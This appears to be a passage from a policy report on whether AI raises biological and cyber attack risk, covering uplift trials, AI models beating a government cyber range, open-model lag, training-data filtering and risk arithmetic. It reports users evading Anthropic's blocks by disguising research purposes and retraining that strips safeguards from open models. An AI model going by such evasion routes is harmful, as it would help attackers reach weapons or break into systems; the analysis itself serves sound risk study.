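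There is a separate dispute about how hard that skill is to acquire. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, object that people use "tacit knowledge" (know-how that is hard to write down) to mean very different things. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

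However, unlike those graduates, the trial participants had no teachers. Most of them failed at their tasks, even though they didn't have to choose the tasks or obtain the materials themselves. They also had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, whereas a patient attacker could take a year.

Nobody in either trial had to obtain materials in secret, produce a dangerous agent in quantity or release it. The trials therefore tested only parts of an attack, and the parts they left out may be the hardest. The AI governance research centre GovAI says in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. It would like to see one every six months.

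### People who already have the skills

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about trained people than about novices. One reason to agree with them is that an attack must succeed at every stage, so if a biologist is already good at laboratory work, her chance of success depends more on the stages where AI might help.

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the third of its planned levels of safeguards. It did not think the model needed the fourth, but was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". The card for Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level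 biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

Such a trial tests only planning, and its participants would never carry out the plan. But it does show that AI gives some help even to experts, who have less to learn than novices do. Both companies have since released stronger models.

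In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company blocked the conversations voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist against such use. The cases show that working scientists bring sensitive questions to chatbots, but not that any of these scientists wanted a weapon, because much research on dangerous pathogens is equally useful for vaccines and weapons. It is also unclear how much Claude contributed that a colleague or a journal could not have. Anthropic could find the cases only because Claude runs on computers that it can monitor, so nobody knows how many similar conversations people have had with models on their own machines.

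AI is less good at deciding what to do next in a real research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next step, then graded each agent's choice against what the scientists had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Some of the unmet criteria may not reflect errors, because a scientist could reasonably disagree with some of the laboratories' decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. This weakness would matter more to an attacker trying to develop something new than to one following a published method.

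Machines are also starting to do some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with breakdowns. Its demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that AutoDNA's builders have not shown that a novice could do dangerous work with it. For now, an attacker without laboratory skills would need access to a laboratory that skilled people keep running.

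### What terrorists have chosen so far

Apart from the trial evidence, sceptics argue that many people already have the relevant skills but almost none of them attack, so a lack of skill does not seem to be what has prevented more biological attacks. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

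Terrorists have overwhelmingly preferred guns, bombs and vehicles, which are cheap and reliable, and the attacker can see immediately whether they have worked. A pathogen may fail without anyone noticing, or kill the attacker first. AI would not change this preference just by telling someone how to make a biological weapon, because instructions do not make the weapon more attractive than a rifle.

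In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. The cult had turned to chemical weapons after failing with biological ones, despite having money and trained scientists, which supports the view that the work is hard. But the cult did want to kill on a very large scale by unusual means, and it fell short partly through incompetence. According to Transformer, its original plan for releasing the sarin could have killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, says researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than they understand how to make an agent. AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics.

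Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answers the sceptics with a different explanation for why attacks are rare. He thinks few of the people who want to kill millions are able to. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one person in a million would start a pandemic given the chance, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If one person in 10,000 had the skill, regardless of motive, we would expect fewer than one person to have both. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, about 80 people would have both.

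According to this argument, the fact that attacks have long been rare is weak evidence about the future, because few people had the skill to carry them out. The argument assumes that AI will spread the skill, which the trials have not shown, that would-be killers are patient and organised enough to use it, and that the number of people with the motive is not close to zero. The sceptics' figure of 10,000 doctorates a year bears on the last assumption, but only for people who finish a doctorate, and they may differ from other people in temperament as well as training.

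### What attackers now do with computers

AI can now do much more than advise on cyber attacks, because a model that can operate a computer can carry out an attack itself. There is also far more evidence about AI's contribution to cyber attacks than to biological ones, because people attack computer systems every day.

This evidence was still fairly reassuring in September 2026, when Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. But on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

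According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to closed ones bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting only known kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy on a network and therefore easy to detect, at least until somebody designs quieter ones. The marginal risk could still be significant, because AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so attackers can make many more attempts even if no single attack does anything new. They can now find within minutes a forgotten password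 that might have gone unnoticed for years.

### What the strongest models can do

The attacks in the November account were mostly against organisations that had neglected basic security. A week later, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest test yet. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has basic security in place and, unlike those in the institute's earlier simulations, no deliberate way in. The models had one goal, to take administrative control of the research systems, and no human help.

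*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a test in which AI models attacked a network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had expected the network to remain unbeaten for much longer. As recently as April, AISI's notable result was that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

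*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The network had automatic protection but no staff to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models skip part of the intended route. The network was also small, with no cloud services. But it lacked the forgotten old equipment that gives attackers an opening in many real organisations, and AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

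AI's success against real products is less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges against real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, the figure rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The best-protected systems may therefore still be out of reach, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets can choose less protected ones.

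The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, Peter Haigh argues that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to technical staff as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. In November the agency had stressed that good practice would stop nearly everything it was seeing, but Zero Energy followed many of those practices and was still compromised.

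An attacker who controls an office network would still have to do more to cause mass casualties. At a hospital they may need to do little more, because doctors need the same computers that criminals lock for ransom. Attacking a power grid usually requires knowledge of specialised control equipment, which Zero Energy did not contain, and engineers may be able to restore power by hand. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) nonetheless warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

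Motive matters in cyber attacks, as it does in biological ones. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money, which they can't collect from a city without power. States are more likely to have both a reason to attack infrastructure and the staff to do it without AI. The least predictable danger comes from people who want to attack infrastructure but previously lacked the staff to do it.

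### How far behind are open models?

The models that solved Zero Energy are closed, so OpenAI can monitor them and refuse requests. How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly developers release open models with the same abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026) matched two Chinese open models with the earlier closed models that performed about as well. The comparison used 70 short tests of particular skills and simulated networks in which a model has to plan and complete a long attack.

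| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About 4 months behind | Just under 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 5 months behind | Below a mid-range closed model released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate from the short tasks is more reliable because there were more of those tasks. In the tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open. Neither open model's safeguards hindered the testers much.

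If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns against relying on projections like this one. Its measurements do not show whether open developers can match the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April. But defenders who hope to use the interval should probably plan for it to last months.

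The lag is much less certain for biology. AISI tested only cyber and warns that its result does not extend to other abilities. If the biological lag is roughly similar, people can already download language models stronger than the ones that failed to help novices in the summer of 2025. Biological design tools often have no lag, because most of them have been open from the start. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between how open these tools are and how easily someone could misuse them, so the riskier tools are about as easy to obtain as the harmless ones. Using them still takes expertise.

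## Did safeguards built in before release make a difference?

Open models are only months behind closed ones, and a developer can't add protections to copies that people have already downloaded. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be built into the model before release. Stable Diffusion's original filter was separate from the model, so users could switch it off. Three months after releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI tried a more durable safeguard, and the result is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of deepfakes.

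### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion (1.x) on pictures from the web with little selection. The pictures included pornography and some images of child abuse. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company used software to remove adult images from the training data, and users complained. In July 2023 Stability AI released a successor, SDXL, whose technical report included no details about sexual images in the training data.

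Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai, a website where hobbyists share altered models and the pictures they make with them. For each generation, they reported the ratio of variants with a sexual-content tag to those without one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that ratio.

| Version | Sexual variants | Other variants (approximate) | Sexual share of all variants |
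|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

They also searched the site's pictures for three sexual terms. The searches returned a total of 128 results for version 2.x, more than 179,000 for 1.x and more than 300,000 for SDXL. The real gap is probably wider, because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

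The number of sexual variants fell about 200-fold from version 1.x to 2.x, but hardly anyone used 2.x for anything, and the number of other variants fell about 80-fold. Relative to other variants, sexual variants fell only by a factor of about 2.5.

Version 2.x may therefore have been unpopular for reasons other than the filter. Stability AI had changed the model's design at the same time, and users on Reddit complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as at sexual content. But the filter may also have caused much of the unpopularity. One user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content, and hobbyists who left for that reason would also have stopped using it for other subjects, such as landscapes and dragons. If so, the factor of 2.5 understates the filter's effect, while the factor of 200 almost certainly overstates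 it.

Sexual use rose again with SDXL, when the company apparently removed the filter, but nobody outside the company knows that it did. Kamachee and colleagues infer the removal partly from the rise in sexual use, so they can't also treat that rise as independent evidence that filtering works. The tags are also an imperfect measure of abuse, because they cover invented people and cartoons as well as real victims.

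The bigger limitation is that version 1.x remained available. Anyone who disliked the filtered model could keep using the unfiltered one, and many evidently did. The counts show that people rarely misused version 2.x, but not that the filter kept anyone from being deepfaked. It might have done so if Stability AI had filtered the first version, because people would have had no earlier free model of similar quality to use instead.

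A more recent study is much less encouraging about what filtering can do against someone deliberately trying to produce abuse images. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested child-safety groups' recommendation to remove pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual images. Removing only abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine things it has seen separately. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images.

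The best of more than 20 automatic methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data still produced the stand-in within a dozen attempts, although the children looked at least six years older. Retraining the models removed the protection that filtering gave, and could do so even if the filter were perfect. Filtering also made the models worse at generating harmless images, such as pictures of playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. They note that other researchers had also got Stable Diffusion 2.x to produce explicit images.

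The two studies are compatible. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined user can do with a filtered model, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what a large number of users did. Most of those users didn't retrain version 2.x, because an easier model was available. How most users behave matters a great deal for deepfakes, but the determined user matters more for a biological weapon.

### The video models that followed

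Part of this history has since been repeated with video generators. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues identified the ten families of open video models then most downloaded from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. They searched for each family on six Reddit forums (three of them sexual), Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models.

Two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search results on the sexual forums and 40% on the others. This suggests that a few developers' choices affect most of the sexual content. But part of the concentration reflects general popularity, since Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the rest.

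The researchers also searched the developers' technical reports for safeguards and asked all ten developers about them, but only one replied. Across the reports and that reply, only two developers said they had filtered sexual material from their training data, and none described releasing the model in stages or making it resistant to retraining. Five licences prohibited intimate deepfakes, but a developer can hardly enforce that ban once strangers have the file. Some developers may have said more in languages other than English.

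Alibaba was one of the two developers that reported filtering, but it described the filtering in one sentence, and its model Wan still became a favourite for sexual videos. The filter may have been weak, or users may have retrained the model, but Alibaba gave too little detail to tell which. A developer's statement that it filtered its data therefore gives little assurance unless someone tests the model, including after retraining. Developers also have a reason to say little about their safeguards, because describing them invites criticism that silent competitors avoid.

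### Is the cat out of the bag?

A developer could reasonably doubt that filtering the next video model would do any good. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already public, so people who want to make abusive videos would use those instead, and filtering would only make the new model less popular. What happened to Stable Diffusion 2.x fits this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument fairly well.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that friction still reduces harm, an argument that depends partly on who the abusers are. Many people who make intimate deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who will use whatever is easiest and may not bother if nothing is easy. As a parallel, Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, which Michael Smith summarised for the Hudson Institute in 2023. When search engines removed links to pirated material, legal sales rose by 11 to 14%, although anyone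 who kept looking could still find pirated copies.

The comparison with film piracy gives the paper's argument only limited support. Someone who can't easily find a pirated film can buy it, so a small obstacle leads them to a legal product they want almost as much. A boy who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no such legal substitute. Removing search links also limits access to copies that already exist, which is more like Civitai's later ban on models of real people than like filtering a model before release. And a rise in legal sales doesn't show how much piracy fell.

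Their better reply is that early choices have lasting effects. Stability AI trained its first models on LAION-5B, a public collection of web images released in March 2022. A researcher reported child abuse images in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version the following August. By then developers had used the original to train models that people still use today. These lasting effects also explain why later safeguards achieve less. A safeguard does the most good in the first model capable of the harm, and each unprotected model of similar quality makes protecting the next one less useful.

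The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes the same difficulty with models that could help with weapons. Around the time Anthropic warned about Claude Opus 4, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated model, R1, which scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but the example shows that one developer's caution doesn't bind other developers.

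In one respect the argument is stronger for weapons than for deepfakes. A teenager may give up on making a fake nude of a classmate if it becomes troublesome, but someone planning a mass killing has every reason to search for the least protected model in the world. The most careless developer's choices then matter more than the average developer's. Added difficulty would still stop less persistent attackers, though it is harder to say how much that is worth when a single success could kill thousands.

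The argument is weaker in another respect. Stable Diffusion 1.x was already good enough for abuse when its filtered successor appeared. No trial has yet shown that an open language model can take a novice through making a pathogen, so such a model may not exist yet, and the developer of the first one would not be too late in adding safeguards. For cyber attacks, it is at least partly too late, because the attackers that the NCSC described in November were already using cheap open models, although only for familiar kinds of attack.

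### Removing dangerous biology from training data

A language model learns most of its facts from its training text, so one way to keep it from learning something is to leave out the relevant documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They used software to compile a list of specialist terms from papers on sensitive but harmless topics, then checked every training document against the list. Over 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged. In one version of the filter, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a less strict version, used for the last part of training, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

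They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with a public set of questions whose answers are harmless in themselves, but knowing them tends to accompany knowledge useful for weapons. On the version hardest to pass by clever guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't suffer noticeably.

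The more important test was whether someone could restore the knowledge by retraining the model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, because they hide the knowledge but leave it in the model. Even retraining on unrelated text can undo them. The filtered models did not relearn the biology from unrelated text, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, which was more than ten times better than the earlier methods.

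Reversing the filter still costs little in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would take less than $100 of computing, provided that someone already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model a little could probably afford to do it for longer. They place more hope in the text being hard to get. Even the harmless material they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous documents would need more expertise to assemble. Someone with that expertise might not need the model much. However, nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be, so this hope is only a plausible guess.

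Later studies suggest that developers can make the knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the figure was only about one 30th. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to be bad at medical text while it learned everything else. Restoring its performance then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

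These numbers are impressive, but they come from small models and from medicine. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. It will miss some, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of harmful text on this scale as the method's critical weakness.

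Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both retraining and a prompt with the answer in it.

In Zhang's computer-based trial, novices with AI did far better than novices who could only search the internet. This is evidence against O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model adds little if it can find dangerous text with a search tool, because a person could find the same text. Zhang's models were unfiltered, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from facts the models remembered and how much from their ability to explain and apply what anyone can look up. If most of it came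 from explaining and applying, filtering removes the less useful part of the help.

Biological design tools are harder to safeguard because most are open and their training data are public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, left viral proteins out of the training data for versions of a widely used protein model. The filtered models were worse at predictions about viruses but about as good at everything else, and the difference grew with model size. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter barely affected predictions for some others. Retraining even the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for under $80 of computing.

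They sensibly conclude that somebody may need to control access to the tools or the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because the models became good at a given family of viruses only after training on examples from that family. Keeping a new, dangerous dataset private could therefore still help a developer limit what a filtered model can do, but it is too late to withhold sequences already in public databases.

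Filtering seems to work better for dangerous biology than for sexual images because the biology depends more on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for such knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data, but badly for general tendencies. Filtering out rude text, for instance, doesn't reliably make a model polite. To make a forbidden sexual image, a model can combine things it learned from ordinary pictures, and a user can use a handful of photographs to teach it a face it hasn't seen, while a laboratory method has more steps to get wrong.

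### Why cyber is harder

Attackers, programmers fixing bugs and security teams testing software all look for places where a program does something its author did not intend. There is therefore no small set of documents on attacking that an AI developer could delete from the training data without also weakening the model's programming and defence skills.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained language models so that knowledge of certain subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, collected in separate modules. After a module was removed, the model performed much as if it had never seen the subject, and modest retraining didn't easily bring the knowledge back. But the text for the cybersecurity module consisted of research papers, while ordinary computer code went into the main part of the model. The experiment therefore shows that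 a developer can remove knowledge of the security literature, but not that the remaining model would be unable to break into computer systems if it were a much stronger programmer.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and this problem is also worse for cyber. For biology, the user first has to find the right document. A cyber attacker often already has the target's software or can examine it from outside, and a capable programmer can find the flaw by studying the software, without a document that describes it.

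According to ITPro, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it described as less advanced at such tasks than Claude Mythos. For a later model, Fable 5, the company instead redirects requests about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Despite the headline, Fable 5 still has those capabilities, since the company also released the same model as a version of Mythos without some of the safeguards. Anthropic describes cybersecurity as particularly challenging because defenders need many of the abilities that attackers would misuse. Redirecting requests can work only while the company runs the model, so a developer releasing open weights couldn't rely on it.

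### Who would buy the safer model?

Stable Diffusion 2.x was safer, but users left it, and the company seems to have given them what they wanted in the next version. This happened because many users wanted what the filter had removed and had alternatives. It is the most discouraging part of the story for anyone hoping that developers will filter voluntarily.

Much the same pressure exists in cyber. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), part of an international report on AI safety, uses programming as its example of a valuable skill that attackers could misuse. Programming is one of the main things people pay for AI to do, so a developer that weakened its model's programming to make it safer would lose far more than its hobbyist users.

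In biology the pressure should be much weaker. Few customers ask a chatbot about enhancing viruses, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no measurable loss in the model's other abilities. Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, would miss the material, and the stricter filter removed over 8% of the documents, many of them surely harmless. Roland and colleagues' modules would let a company sell the complete model to vetted laboratories and a reduced one to everyone else. A developer of open models could publish only the reduced one.

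Some evidence also suggests that developers of biological AI models will filter their training data without being forced to. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of two open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out data on many viruses, even though the models' users are biologists, some of whom presumably study viruses. A general chatbot company would lose less by excluding the same data.

Even if filtering loses a developer few customers, the developer may still have little reason to do it. It has to pay for the work, risk removing something useful and explain what it did, while the benefit goes to people who will never know that an attack was prevented. The silence of nine of the ten video developers shows how little many companies volunteer when nobody requires it. In biology, developers' indifference is likely to be a bigger obstacle than lost sales, but a legal requirement or a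 large customer's insistence could remove it fairly easily.

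## What is a partial reduction worth when one attack can kill thousands?

Filtering a model's training data prevents only some misuse, and the same is true of nearly everything people have tried against deepfakes. Imperfect protection still helps, as defenders of these measures usually argue, and that holds for weapons as well as pictures. But the harm that remains depends on whether it comes as many small incidents or a few large disasters.

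### Two formulas

Suppose that N incidents would each do an amount of harm h, and that a measure prevents a fraction m of them. The harm that remains is

(1 − m)Nh

Hypothetically, a measure that prevents 90% of 100,000 cases of deepfake abuse leaves about 10,000 victims. If the cases are independent, chance would usually change that total by no more than about 200. A government can fund support for that many people and start work on the next measure.

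With rare disasters, people mostly want to know whether one will happen at all. If disasters strike independently at an average rate of r a year, the expected number over T years is rT, and the measure reduces it to (1 − m)rT. The chance of at least one is then

1 − exp(−(1 − m)rT)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential term is the chance of getting through the whole period without a disaster. The table works through another invented case, in which the expected number is five if nobody does anything.

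| Share of disasters prevented | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

A 90% reduction in deepfake abuse spares nine in ten victims, but the same reduction in biological or cyber attacks would still leave a 39% chance of a disaster. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a reduction of about 99%.

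Partial reductions are useful even against weapons because they lower expected harm, which falls by 90% in both examples. If each disaster kills 100,000 people, a 90% cut reduces expected deaths from 500,000 to 50,000. Even a 50% cut prevents an average of 2.5 disasters and 250,000 deaths. The last column of the table doesn't show this benefit because a 50% cut barely changes the chance of at least one disaster.

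Five expected disasters is also a very pessimistic assumption. When a disaster is unlikely, the chance of at least one falls almost in proportion to the cut. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%, and a 90% cut lowers it to 1%. Most published estimates for human-caused epidemics are around 1% a year or less, which over a decade is much closer to this example than to the one in the table.

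### What the cut leaves behind

The two kinds of harm differ mainly in what remains after the cut and whether people can tolerate it. In the deepfake example, about 10,000 people almost certainly still suffer abuse. Society can carry on and keep trying to reduce that number, though this is no comfort to the victims. In the disaster example, a 90% cut leaves a 61% chance of no disaster, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more. The average toll is 50,000 deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or at least 100,000.

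There are decent reasons to mind this, unless one cares only about expected deaths. When an epidemic fills the hospitals, some people who have heart attacks also die for lack of care, so the harm can grow faster than the number of infections. Raising the reduction from 90% to 99% saves only a tenth as many lives, on average, as the first 90% did, but it lowers the chance of at least one disaster by another 34 percentage points. A government that would pay as much for that increase as for the first 90% must think that a disaster does much more harm than its death toll shows.

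The second formula assumes that disasters are independent, but terrorism often comes in waves. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that one shocking event can inspire imitators. For a given average number of attacks, clustering raises both the chance that a country has none and the chance that it has several. The formula then overstates the chance of at least one attack and does not estimate how many more might follow.

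### Whom the measure stops

Both formulas treat m as a known number, but m depends on who is trying to misuse the model as well as on the mitigation. A value measured on deepfakes therefore may not apply to weapons.

Suppose a given level of friction stops 95% of casual misusers and 10% of determined ones. Of 1,000 people who might make an intimate deepfake, 900 are casual, including many teenagers. The friction stops 855 of the casual misusers and 10 of the determined ones, so m is about 87%. Of 1,000 people who might attempt a mass killing, only 100 are casual. The same friction stops 95 of them and 90 of the determined ones, so m is about 19%. These numbers are invented, but m is always an average over the people who would otherwise try, so a figure from one population can be badly wrong for another.

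Some evidence suggests that people with a serious purpose do work around obstacles. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that users in Anthropic's five biological cases had got past regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Few casual users would take that trouble. However, these people were scientists who may not have wanted a weapon, and the company picked the cases because they were unusual. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes the company as saying that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases therefore show that determined users exist, but not how common they are.

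Determined people can also be incompetent. Righetti cites a database of terrorists' attempts to get unconventional weapons, in which 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. He suspects that such records overstate success because failures are harder to see. In two studies of people who planned attacks alone, between a fifth and a quarter had revealed details of their plans to somebody. Friction may not deter an attacker like this, but it gives him more things to get wrong and more time when somebody might notice him.

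Friction might even discourage him from trying. Righetti assumes that trained biologists who could make a virus are ten times as likely to try as science graduates who could, partly because people are more willing to attempt what they expect to succeed at. By the same reasoning, he assumes that AI would double the graduates' willingness. A safeguard that makes success look unlikely should therefore discourage some people who sincerely want to kill, so the 10% in the example could be much too low.

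On the other hand, stopping somebody who would have failed anyway saves no lives. For this purpose m should measure the harm prevented, which can differ enormously from the number of people stopped. Imagine 100 attacks, of which 99 would kill ten people each and one would kill a million. A measure that stops the 99 prevents 99% of attacks but only about 0.1% of deaths. Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events dominate the total, and epidemics are a standard example. Righetti compares several estimates of how many people an average epidemic kills, most of them between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

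The attacker's skill matters as much as the scale of the attack. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees and 200 million others who could afford to attempt an attack. On his figures, the biologists are fewer than one in 1,000 of the total but account for about two-thirds of today's risk that somebody will release a virus. Safeguards on AI models reduce this part of the risk least, because the biologists are the group that can most easily manage without a model's help.

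AI would change who is dangerous. Righetti considers a future in which AI helps an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. In that future, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and graduates without a laboratory doctorate come to account for most of the risk. Model safeguards should work best against these graduates, because they would depend on the model and many could not remove its protections themselves. This is a good reason not to assume that m must be tiny for weapons. But the forecasters whose answers Righetti uses expected most successful novices to be unusually persistent, and such people are the hardest to discourage.

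Both formulas apply to cyber attacks. One describes everyday crime, and the other describes the rare attack that cripples a country's hospitals or power supply. Everyday crime is common enough to study. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, including only those with enough detail, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. A measure that stopped half of everyday criminals would do a great deal of good even if every state-backed team still succeeded.

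Developers can make such partial reductions in open models too. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open model, while keeping its general programming skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Removing the data would probably hinder an amateur more than an experienced team, so m depends on the attacker here too.

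### Forecasts with and without safeguards

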